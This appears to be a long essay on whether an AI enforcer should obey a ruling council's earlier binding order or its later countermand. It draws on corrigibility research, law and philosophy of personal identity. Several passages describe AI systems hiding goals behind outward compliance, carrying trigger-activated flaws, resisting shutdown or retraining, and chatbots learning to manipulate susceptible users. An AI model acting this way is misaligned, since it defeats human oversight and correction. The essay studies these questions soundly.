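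*Freeing Thucydides* answers the worry about verification by arguing that a deal only has to be better than the alternative. That seems right for two commanders who would otherwise go to war. A commenter on the post warns that leaders who can't bear the risk of losing may start a war before any deal is ready.

A treaty also does little for people who are not party to it. The post warns that if the AIs are loyal to the leaders personally, the leaders could take everything from everyone else and lock that in. It also predicts that small agreements will lead to larger, permanent ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that such agreements could be set up to last even if both sides came to regret them. The council and its rival would therefore need to decide at the start whether they could end the treaty by mutual agreement.

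### Where the scheme can break

**Unforeseen cases.** Suppose people learn to copy a prisoner's mind onto a computer, and a later government wants to torment the copy. The council never discussed this. Its stored AI could give a ruling, but somebody would first have to explain what such a copy is and whether it can suffer, and that explanation could decide the result. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some copies of the AI help choose what the others hear. If the AI copies still disagree, the institution can pick an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, such as banning the practice until they agree.

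An order can become unclear when the concepts in it change meaning. In the order against "extending our rule", "our" refers to five separate people with one body each. If a member can copy herself, it may be unclear whether the copy is one of "us". Researchers call this an ontological crisis, in which an AI has a goal defined by a picture of the world that it no longer holds. Storing the order perfectly preserves its wording, but doesn't settle what the words now refer to.

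Tests for drift can mistake learning for drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving a less experienced copy of an AI an honest summary of what the experienced AI now thinks. If the copy is sure that the experienced AI has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, that is evidence of drift. But suppose the experienced AI has studied thousands of prisoners and concluded that long solitary confinement is torture. If the council had firmly told the copy that it was not, the copy might reject this conclusion as drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection, which they hope many people would want. An institution that feared drift enough could stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

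The scheme preserves whatever goal the AI has when the council approves it. If that goal is slightly wrong, all the stored copies will contain the same mistake, and the reloaded original will approve successors that share it. Majority voting removes random errors, but not errors that every voter shares.

Such a mistake could be hard to detect. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that training an AI on a written constitution, and penalising it when it breaks the rules, can produce an AI that complies outwardly while pursuing goals of its own. It also claims that a superintelligence would certainly hide such goals. The argument doesn't support that certainty, but the council would still have to rule out hidden goals before giving up the power to correct its AI.

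Finnveden and colleagues think that a regime with no rivals would find this problem easier. It could use AI at about human level, accept an expensive and inefficient design, and take as long as it liked to study how the AI worked. Approximate success might be enough for an order such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, where the important violations are obvious. This argument is weaker for a superintelligence, because its testers would be less capable than it is.

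Testing could also miss a flawed AI that behaves well until it sees a signal the testers can't fake, such as the prime factors of a huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever such an input appears and examining its internal workings for signs of a hidden goal, though neither method is certain to work.

An enforcer that has to compete with other AIs may be unable to keep its original rules. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents, each with a constitution that it updates. The agents trade with one another and decide how much to share with humans and how much to invest in expansion. The paper uses evolutionary game theory to predict which constitutions will be common in the long run. In a world like that, the council's order would survive only if an AI that followed it could keep up with the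 others.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers on lock-in underrate the power of markets and democracies to undo early advantages. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Competitors found new ways to use resources, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. This is a good reason to doubt that any commander will gain complete control. It is less reassuring about a commander who already has it, because the AI could forbid the trade, competition and voting that the argument relies on.

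Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing information and defending a dominant institution than about giving an AI the right goals and keeping them stable. They also think careful moral thinking might lead all AIs to similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. An institution could then keep its original values only by refusing to think about some questions. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could give up growth and technological progress. The scheme is therefore most likely to work in the form that leaves the least room to correct a mistake.

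### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts several parts of this account. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to a book in which MacAskill made a similar argument, he objects that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age.

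Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* explains this decay. Programmers keep changing a large software system to suit new hardware and new demands. The changes tangle together parts that used to be separate, so each change takes more work than the last, until it is easier to start again. He thinks legal codes, firms and empires decay in similar ways, and asks whether a world government would too.

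The scheme answers part of this objection. An archived copy doesn't decay, because nobody changes it, and the institution can return to it whenever the working system goes wrong. But the copy can only judge, while the AIs that run the police and the army have to adapt to a changing world, and Hanson would expect them to decay. An institution could avoid this by halting change everywhere, but that would require enormous sacrifices from the people living under it. Hanson wonders whether very simple systems with few connections between their parts would decay less. If so, the council has another reason to choose a short list of prohibitions over a full set of values.

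He also argues that an AI with fixed values would still have to take over the world. He thinks this would require an unlikely "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI becomes far more capable than everyone else combined. Karnofsky's three ways for competition to end partly answer this objection, since two of them do not need a single winner. The council could also enforce an order within its own country without ruling the world, although the order might then last only until a stronger rival arrived.

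Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. This bears on whether an order could last forever, but it wouldn't help anyone living under a bad one before then.

MacAskill's book proposes limiting competition between nations, so that humanity has time to reflect before anyone fixes its values. Hanson's most troubling objection is that a central power strong enough to impose those limits could itself cause the lock-in. MacAskill had acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. The council's clause against permanent orders has the same difficulty, because the AI must be powerful enough to stop anyone from giving such an order. A narrow clause limits what the AI is supposed to do with that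 power, but does not make the AI less powerful.

### How people overruled a machine in 2016

A computer system has already enforced rules that many of its users came to regret. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain). A program controlled the fund's money.

In June 2016, an attacker discovered that the program paid out money before updating the account balance. By repeating a withdrawal request within a single transaction, the attacker drained about $60 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). Ethereum had carried out the program exactly as written, but the program didn't do what the investors had intended.

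The program also contained a delay that kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for about 27 days (Ethereum Foundation, *Critical update re DAO vulnerability*, 2016), which gave people time to argue about what to do. Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, so the foundation turned to the community.

On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners, who add new entries to the ledger, were working on the new version. Others continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the gains. Morris (2016) reported that the attacker held about 5% of Ethereum Classic's tokens, worth around $7 million. Morris also thought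 that the promise of replacing institutions and laws with code might be finished.

People could overrule Ethereum because its rules had force only as long as enough of them ran the software. The software could not detect or stop a plan to replace it, but a superintelligence under MacAskill's scheme could. It would control the police and the army, block any attempt to build a disloyal AI, and have copies of itself in places the council might not be able to reach.

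A commander could repeat what Ethereum's users did only if people still controlled the computers that the AI needed. If the council's five members controlled those computers, a corrupted council could cancel the order as easily as a wiser one. Ethereum avoided this problem by spreading control among many operators, so that no small group could change the rules alone. The council could likewise divide control of its AI's hardware among independent operators, and let a large majority of them switch to a new version of the AI. A corrupted council might still bribe or threaten the operators, as some presidents did with legislators and judges. The operators would also have to act before the AI could build and run computers without them.

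## What an obedient AI does when the commander countermands the order

The council's AI takes its orders from the same five people it has to restrain, so those orders can conflict. Ethereum's software never faced this problem because nobody built it to take orders. On Monday the five tell the AI to stop them from extending their rule, and to ignore any later order to let them. On Tuesday they give that order. Whether the AI keeps stopping them or gives way, it disobeys one of the two orders.

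Obedience alone can't settle which order the AI should follow, because both orders come from the same people with the same authority. The AI also needs a rule for ranking orders given at different times, and it needs that rule before it has to choose between them.

### Why the latest order usually wins

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, by Max Harms and Ram Potham, proposes an AI whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Harms thinks such an AI should respect earlier commands but follow current ones when the two conflict. His list of open questions about corrigibility includes why current commands should take priority.

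The forum post that began from the intuition that the latest command should win illustrates the question with an example. On Monday the commander tells the AI to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday she tells it to buy oranges instead. Almost everyone expects the AI to buy oranges, but the obvious explanations don't quite work.

An AI that served only the commander of the present moment would never obey anything, because every order takes some time to arrive. Tuesday's commander usually knows more than she did before, but this doesn't justify giving her order priority. People also forget things, and a student who knew more in term time doesn't lose her authority over the summer. Giving priority to greater knowledge would also favour next month's commander, who may know more still, and an AI that refused today's order for that reason would not be corrigible.

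A better explanation is that the commander can know on Tuesday what was ordered on Monday, but can only guess on Monday what Tuesday's order will be. This explanation works for the fruit example but is weaker for the council, because Monday's council foresaw Tuesday's request and gave its order to defeat it.

The present commander can also answer questions about cases that Monday's commander failed to foresee and so couldn't address in any note she left. This matters most when an order needs revising. According to the post, corrigibility requires that the commander keep the ability to correct the AI, rather than favouring the present for its own sake. A later order must therefore win eventually, though not necessarily at once.

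### Five ways to rank orders

The post tests this conclusion on five imaginary agents.

| Agent | How it ranks conflicting orders | Can the commander correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each order outranks all earlier ones | Yes |
| Past-favouring | Orders from some earlier time rank highest | Yes, unless that time is too long ago |
| Delayed | Each order outranks earlier ones, but only after a wait | Yes, unless the wait is extreme |
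| Time-neutral | Every order counts equally, whatever its date | Only with great effort |
| Reverse | Each order outranks all later ones | No |

The time-neutral agent becomes harder to correct with every order, though it may sound fair. Suppose the commander asks for apples every day for 364 days, then the price jumps and she asks for oranges. The agent counts 364 votes for apples and one for oranges. She would have to ask for oranges 364 more times before it bought any.

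The past-favouring agent may be the one the council wants, depending on how it picks the earlier time. An agent that gives most weight to what the commander ordered 24 hours ago only delays corrections, because today's correction will rank highest tomorrow. If it instead gives most weight to one fixed date, it will never accept a correction unless the order from that date allows it. The post calls loyalty to a fixed moment clearly incorrigible, and the council is asking for this loyalty on one subject, where it wants a reverse agent, while keeping a standard agent on most others.

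The post leaves open whether a command can bind an agent to ignore later commands. Following such a command might be corrigible behaviour, or it might require the AI to make itself incorrigible first.

### The AI's choice on Monday

Harms's partial answer is that a corrigible AI should ultimately obey an order that will predictably weaken its commander or make the AI less corrigible. In one of his fictional examples, a man called Prince orders his AI to answer to his friend Harry as well. The AI warns him that this seems a very bad idea by its own standards, checks that he is sure, and then changes itself.

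A reader asked Harms whether an AI that cared only about today's commander would rebuild itself to stay loyal to that person's present wishes. Harms replied that a corrigible AI would normally report this as a possible flaw. But if the commander clearly wanted the AI to put them ahead of all their future selves, he thought his mathematical account implied the AI would comply. The council's AI would then warn the five members on Monday, make sure they understood, and alter itself, so that by Tuesday it would no longer be corrigible on this subject.

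Another of the stories supports the opposite conclusion. While Prince is asleep, Harry tells the AI to stop answering to Prince. The AI refuses unless Prince understands the change and agrees to it. Monday's council makes a similar request about Tuesday's council, which can't agree because it doesn't exist yet. The idea of corrigibility doesn't determine whether the two councils are one commander or two. If they are one, the AI should comply after giving its warning, and if they are two, it should refuse.

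Harms also found that much depends on how an AI weighs different moments. He tried scoring an AI on how well it empowered its commander at each moment, then averaging the scores equally. Under this score, an early order to turn everything into paperclips could stand forever, however often the commander later took it back. Harms saw that this might be useful, because an early order to make the world good would also stand if the commander developed a brain tumour and tried to revoke it. But the same AI might refuse to shut down, since its commander would lose its help at every later moment. Harms rejected the equal average and preferred to give most weight to the present. He has since warned that his formulas are critically flawed, but the trade-off is clear without them.

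A council adds a difficulty because its members can contradict each other within a single meeting. Suppose four members say to keep the order, and then a fifth says to cancel it. An AI that follows the most recent statement would cancel the order, but it would have kept it if the fifth member had spoken first. To avoid this, the AI has to treat the members' statements as votes on one decision and count them by an agreed rule.

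Stopping the AI may need a different rule from redirecting it. In Harms's stories, Harry alone can't make the AI change whom it serves, but he can make it shut down, though it first shouts to wake Prince. Under a similar rule, a single council member could halt the enforcer but not give it a new purpose.

### Guessing what the commander really wants

The AI might try to work out which order the commander really endorses and follow that one, rather than ranking orders by date. For example, an order that a council gave calmly on Monday may represent its members' views better than one it gave on Tuesday after being flattered.

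Some researchers hope to make AI safe in a similar way, by giving it the goal of satisfying people's preferences while leaving it unsure what they are. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 40% chance that the booking is bad for Alice and she turns it down, and a 60% chance that she accepts a booking worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the assistant does better by letting her overrule it.

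That advantage comes entirely from the assistant's uncertainty. Suppose it studies Alice until it is sure that the booking is worth between 20 and 40 to her, with an average of 30. If there is a one in ten chance that Alice will refuse by mistake, asking is worth only 27, so the assistant does better by booking without asking.

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, the central objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty about its goal is that its reason to defer can run out. People might tell the AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the AI may find it even better to keep running and learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, or "fully updated", it has no reason left to defer.

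This might not matter if the AI had learned people's preferences correctly, but it is dangerous if the AI is certain and wrong. If it is convinced that Alice loves vanilla ice cream, it may assume she asks for chocolate only because she is embarrassed about her plain tastes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips and is unsure only which colour people like best. It therefore has a reason to ask people about colours, but not whether they want paperclips at all.

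A binding order creates much the same situation by decree. On Monday, the council in effect tells the AI that nothing its members later say about extending their rule is evidence of what they want. The AI is then certain about that one subject, however little it has learned. Even a good argument on Tuesday can't change its conclusion.

An AI that was free to weigh the evidence would have a different fault. It would judge both councils and treat their words as only part of the evidence. If a scan of the members' brains revealed more than anything they said, the AI could overrule both Monday's order and Tuesday's.

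### When a repair looks like a countermand

Suppose that after a year, engineers find that the AI wrongly counts all physical restraint as torture, so it stops ambulance crews from strapping injured people to stretchers. The council tells it to accept a correction. This looks to the AI just like the request that Monday's council warned it about, because the people it has to constrain want to change what it counts as torture. If it resists the correction, it will keep stopping the ambulance crews.

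The AI could also resist changes that have nothing to do with torture. Engineers repair an AI by retraining it, switching it off or replacing it, and each of these could also remove the order. An AI guarding the order therefore has a reason to block all three, even when the engineers only want to fix how it runs the power grid. It might let harmless repairs through, but the engineers would then depend on its judgment of what was harmless, and the fault might lie in that judgment.

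*Corrigibility Transformation* argues that even without such an order, an AI may resist retraining as well as shutdown, because many partly learned goals give it an incentive to avoid further changes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues for corrigibility partly on the grounds that developers train an AI in stages, first to predict text, then to answer questions, and then for further tasks. If the AI resists change after one stage, the developers can't use the next to correct what went wrong.

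Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button, or to cause someone to press it, even when doing so leaves them worse off. The council's AI would have a similar reason to interfere with Tuesday's request. It could refuse the request, but it might find it easier to prevent the council from making it.

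*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels. Engineers could use such a channel to fix the stretcher fault. But if the council controls the channel, its members can also use it to remove the order on Tuesday.

### What happens when a parliament binds itself

Lawyers have long faced the same conflict between earlier and later commands. Their usual rule is that a later law repeals an earlier law it conflicts with. One justification is that the later legislature knows about the earlier law and means to replace it. The rule does not settle what should happen when the earlier law forbids its own repeal.

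The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two meanings of parliamentary sovereignty. If sovereignty is "continuing", every parliament has full power at every moment, so none can limit the next. If it is "self-embracing", a parliament can use its full power to limit itself, which leaves its successors with less. Hart thought neither kind is logically required. Which kind a country has depends on the rule its courts and officials accept.

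The standard agent treats its commander's authority as continuing, whereas an AI that changes itself on Monday and refuses the countermand on Tuesday treats that authority as self-embracing. The council can't choose between these just by wording its order more firmly, because the AI needs a rule for how much force to give the wording.

Britain has mostly followed the continuing view. In 2011 its Parliament fixed elections five years apart and required two thirds of MPs to vote for an early one. In 2019 the government failed three times to get that many votes. Parliament then set an election date through an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority, and the election went ahead.

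New South Wales shows how a limit can hold. In 1929 its parliament passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the upper house or to repeal that requirement. After a change of government, both houses passed bills to repeal the requirement and abolish the upper house. Members of the upper house sued, and the courts ruled that the bills needed a referendum, a ruling the Privy Council in London upheld in 1932. The drafters had closed the simplest loophole by protecting the requirement itself from repeal. But the judges also relied on a British law of 1865, which the New South Wales parliament couldn't overrule and which required colonial legislatures to follow their own procedures for such changes.

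A clause that applies to itself raises a logical puzzle, which the Danish jurist Alf Ross set out. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution sets the procedure for amending the constitution. Suppose Danes use it to replace section 88 with an easier procedure. The new procedure gets all its authority from the old one, yet it contradicts the requirement that the constitution be amended only by the old procedure. Ross argued that a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts its premise. He therefore proposed an unwritten rule behind section 88, under which people should obey the authority that section 88 creates until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. Hart replied that there was no contradiction, because the two procedures apply at different times.

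Ross's unwritten rule matters more to the council than the logic does. An AI with this kind of rule would obey the council until the council named something else to obey. The council could then name Monday's order as its successor, and the AI would have no reason to go back to obeying the council on Tuesday. An AI trained to always give the present council the last word would follow the same order only until the council withdrew it. Whoever trains the AI therefore decides whether the council can issue a binding order.

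### Three ways around the conflict

The council might ask for an AI that obeys it on everything except extending its rule. Researchers once had a similar idea, according to the summary of Harms's interview with Wiblin. They hoped to give an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and make it corrigible as well. This is fragile because the main goal creates drives that work against corrigibility. Stopping the council from extending its rule is also a goal, so it would create the same drives.

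The exception would be much safer if the AI only had to refuse its help. An AI that won't plan the cancellation of an election, but lets engineers retrain it or switch it off, has no need to protect itself. The council can replace it with an AI that will help, but that takes time and probably requires the cooperation of engineers, who may object or tell others. This restores a little of the check that presidents faced when they needed judges and legislators to go along.

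A delay before new orders take effect avoids making the AI permanently incorrigible. If an order to drop the clause takes effect after 90 days, the AI follows Monday's order for those 90 days and Tuesday's after that. The delay helps against a passing temptation but not against a lasting love of power.

The delay must also apply to any order to shorten it, or the council could remove it immediately. But if the AI is stopping ambulance crews, the council can't wait 90 days to repair it. An instant shutdown would deal with the emergency, but it would also let the council switch the AI off and use another one. The forum post doesn't establish how long a delay must be before it makes an AI incorrigible, and the answer depends partly on what is at stake. If the council has five years in office and the delay is six, no countermand can take effect during its term.

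The council could also have a separate system, a guard, enforce the order whatever the council said later, while the obedient AI followed the council on everything else.Ney system would have to choose between Monday's order and Tuesday's. But the council could order the obedient AI to disable the guard. To prevent this, the guard would have to be at least as capable as the obedient AI, or control something it needed, such as its computers. Otherwise the obedient AI would have to refuse orders to attack the guard, which brings back the narrow exception.

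A corrigible AI might also be reluctant to build the guard, because the council would be deliberately asking for an agent that its own members couldn't correct. In Harms's stories, the AI makes copies of itself only after repeated warnings, and tests each one to make sure it will obey Prince. It believes that creating agents he can't correct would reliably disempower him.

A separate guard has the advantage that it can be much simpler than the AI it restrains. A device that withdraws computing power from the council on a fixed date doesn't have to judge what counts as torture, and engineers could check it far more thoroughly than a superintelligence. It would work for the promise to leave office, but a clause that needs interpretation would need a more intelligent guard, which could have the faults that make repair necessary. The engineers would also need a way to repair the guard that the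 council couldn't use to disable it.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have rules for conflicting instructions, though they wrote them for ordinary users and businesses, not rulers. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, a later instruction replaced an earlier one if both had the same level of authority. An instruction from a higher level took priority regardless of when it was given. A business could therefore bind its customers, but if a customer told the model on Monday to ignore what she said on Tuesday, the general rule was that the model should follow Tuesday's instruction.

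Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sometimes has Claude rank instructions by their content. If a business gives Claude conflicting instructions, one more permissive and one more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. A similar rule would favour Monday's council, because its order restricts what the AI may do for the members. But it would also favour a council of zealots that had forbidden the AI to discuss doubts about the faith.

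The constitution puts a very high priority on people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist shutdown or retraining. It must also never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

Under these rules, Claude should refuse to help the council stay in office illegally, with or without an order from Monday. It should also refuse the part of Monday's order to fight off its own engineers. An order that entrenched the council's rule over everyone else would conflict with the ban on seizing power. But these protections depend on Anthropic, which can rewrite the constitution and train a new model on it. In Hart's terms, the company's authority over its models is continuing.

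Tests of how models handle a countermanded binding order would be useful, but there is very little research on corrigibility. Harms told Wilbin in 2025 that effectively nobody was working on it full-time. He has suggested some cheap experiments, including one that needs no AI. Researchers would explain corrigibility to volunteers, describe a situation, and ask what a perfectly corrigible agent would do. If volunteers who understood the idea mostly agreed, that would be evidence that it is clear enough to train into an AI. The council's two orders would make a good question for this quiz. If careful volunteers agreed about the oranges but split over the council, training an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour would probably leave its answer on Tuesday to chance.

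## Whether the earlier or the later self should decide

Engineers could train the council's AI to obey either Monday's order or Tuesday's, so someone has to decide whether it should obey the earlier council or the later one. Philosophers have long argued about when a person's earlier self may overrule their later self.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, which he does in middle age. When he was young, he had told her that if he lost his ideals, she should think of him as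 having ceased to exist and of the man asking as his "corrupted later self".

Parfit thinks most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, whatever he told them at the time. His example is almost the same as the council's. A general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, then tells them to retreat. Parfit says they should obey the second order.

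Addiction, pain or extraordinary temptation can cloud a person's judgment, which is why Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied. But the Russian's wife has no reason to think her husband is confused. She can believe he hasn't released her from her promise only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she made it to.

Parfit thinks this belief makes sense. He holds that psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, are what matters in a person's survival. When few of these links remain, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married. Her promise would then be like a promise to someone who has since died, and nobody could release her from it.

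There are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and Parfit accepts that people could talk about past and new selves insincerely. A bank robber might say that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. The council might likewise claim that it was no longer the council that gave Monday's order. On Parfit's reasoning this would backfire, because the new council would give up its power to release the AI from that order.

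When Parfit first published the example, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man spoke only of his "later self". Parfit added the word "corrupted" later, and it expresses the young man's own judgment. A zealot could extract the same promise from his wife and call any future doubts corruption. Parfit's reasoning would hold her to it just as firmly, because it depends on how much her husband has changed, not on whether he has changed for the worse.

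### Whose land was it?

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of selves for the sake of argument and finds that it undermines the example. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. But the land will belong to the older man. If he is so different from the younger man that he can't cancel the promise, then the younger man was giving away somebody else's inheritance.

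The council has the same difficulty, because the more it insists that its later self will be a stranger, the less right it has to give that stranger orders. The promise to leave office is less open to this objection than the Russian's gift, because power after the end of the term doesn't belong to any version of the council. An order forbidding the members ever to change their religion would be open to it.

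Beck also points out that if twenty years have made the husband a new self, they have probably done the same to his wife, and she may no longer be bound by a promise her earlier self made. Beck adds that if losing his ideals counts as the husband's death, she is now his widow and no longer his wife, and the document required his wife's consent. An AI that kept an untouched copy of itself would avoid the first problem. It could still be the same promisor centuries after the people it made the promise to had changed beyond recognition.

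The husband has also not changed completely. He keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him. Beck concludes that she is still partly bound by the promise, that he keeps some of his power to release her from it, and that no one knows whether the two cancel out.

### One life to lead

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's 1989 paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* answers Parfit with an argument about action. People have many conflicting desires but only one body to act with, so they have to settle on one thing to do. Careers, friendships and most other things that matter to people take years, so pursuing them also requires people to treat their future selves as the same agent. Korsgaard therefore reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

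On this view, people can change drastically and remain the same person, as long as the changes come from their own actions or from reactions they are responsible for. If a surgeon secretly alters someone's character, the continuity breaks. For the Russian, the cause of the change would therefore matter more than its size. If he spent twenty years thinking about land reform and changed his mind, he is still the man who asked for the promise, and he can release his wife from it. If he changed his mind because somebody drugged him, she should refuse to be released from it.

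This is close to the distinction between correction and corruption, but the two do not always match. A council member might reason her way to the view that the suffering of enemies does not count. That change would be a corruption even though she was its author. Korsgaard also admits it is hard to say whether someone who changes after a tragedy has changed herself or has been changed by events. Power raises the same difficulty, since few rulers decide to become fond of deference. Korsgaard holds that desires people have examined and endorsed are more truly their own than desires that merely arose in them. An AI that followed her view might therefore ask a member who had come to love the palace whether he endorsed that feeling.

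Korsgaard's argument also applies to groups. She compares a person to a state, which citizens create by agreeing on how decisions will be made and whose will count. By that standard, Tuesday's council is the same agent as Monday's if it decides by the same rules, even if some of its members are new. It could then cancel the order, unless the rules had removed its power over that subject. Monday's order might have been one more decision or a change to the rules, and the lawyers were divided over the same question about parliaments that bind themselves.

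Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, defends Parfit against Korsgaard. He grants that friendships and projects take time, but a rewarding project may last only a few weeks, and friendships can survive large changes in the people involved. Korsgaard's argument therefore shows that people need some continuity, not that each must be one agent for a lifetime. Anomaly also sees no reason for a present self to carry out a past self's plans if they now go against its interests. This criticism matters little for a council with a five-year term, which is a single project, but much more for an order meant to last fifty years.

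Another possibility is that neither the self who commits nor the self who acts should decide. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) proposes that people who commit themselves aim at unity with a perspective later than both. For the council, this could be the view its members will take once they have retired. Deferring to that view is appealing because the members will no longer have power to lose. But an AI told to satisfy the retired members would have years to influence what they came to think.

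### When the later self has dementia

People with dementia may change as much as Parfit's Russian, and doctors sometimes have to choose between what a patient once wrote and what the patient seems to want now. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who spent her days painting the same picture and opening her book at random pages. A medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed Alzheimer's.

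Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying food, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a good one. Margo still had experiential interests. She had formed a view of her whole life when she was competent, but she could no longer do so. Dworkin concluded that her earlier decision should govern and that the doctors should let her die.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the doctors would be sacrificing a contented patient to a theory. Many people don't care much about giving their lives a coherent shape. People who sign such documents may know little about dementia and imagine it as worse than it is, and Margo could no longer correct the mistake. Dresser thought the patient's present interests should come first.

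In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia, and that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. Once she was in a nursing home, she could no longer make that judgment. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, and her family held her when she moved during the procedure.

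A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on a written request for euthanasia that a patient made before advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. The other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and doctors must watch for signs that the request no longer fits the patient's situation. If a directive is unclear, doctors may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient meant.

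Dutch law thus gives some weight to both sides of the dispute. The earlier self's request makes euthanasia possible, but the patient must also be suffering now, so Margo would not qualify no matter how clearly she had written her directive.

A binding order with the same structure would let the AI act only if Monday's order called for it and the facts on Tuesday independently supported it. But even Dworkin's argument gives the council little reason to overrule its later self. His argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to judge her own life, and the psychiatric directives described earlier depend on a similar loss. The council will still be able to judge for itself on Tuesday.

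### A model of changing values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a small binding order. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget what she said and order her some fast food. The assistant might obey either request. But if it has learned to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels content. Alice will then approve of what it did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

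Carroll and colleagues built a model of such cases. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes actions that change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores every step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the scoring change too. It has five parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ, the set of possible states of mind of the person. Each one, θ, covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
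- A, the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state of mind θ′ if the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

The AI can influence the person because the person's next state of mind (θ′) depends partly on the AI's action (a). The person can score the same step differently in each state of mind, so the designers have to choose which scores the AI should maximise. Sometimes one plan is best by the scores from every state of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no such plan exists.

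The main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the AI stops showing it. Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even if he comes to believe it, so he scores each showing at −100. Influenced Bob scores each showing at +100 because he always wants to see the content, even if he stops believing it. The table scores doing nothing at 0 and assumes Bob starts in his natural state.

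| Objective | Whose score counts | Total for three showings | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Shows him nothing |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | +300 | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist |

Under real-time reward, the AI accepts Bob's dislike of the first showing because his later approval makes up for it. Influencing him gives the AI a higher reward from the third step onwards. Under final reward, it does so even if there is only one step, because natural Bob's objections never count.

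These objectives resemble methods that companies already use. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommendation systems that learn from clicks, and final reward to chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest.

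### What goes wrong with serving the first self

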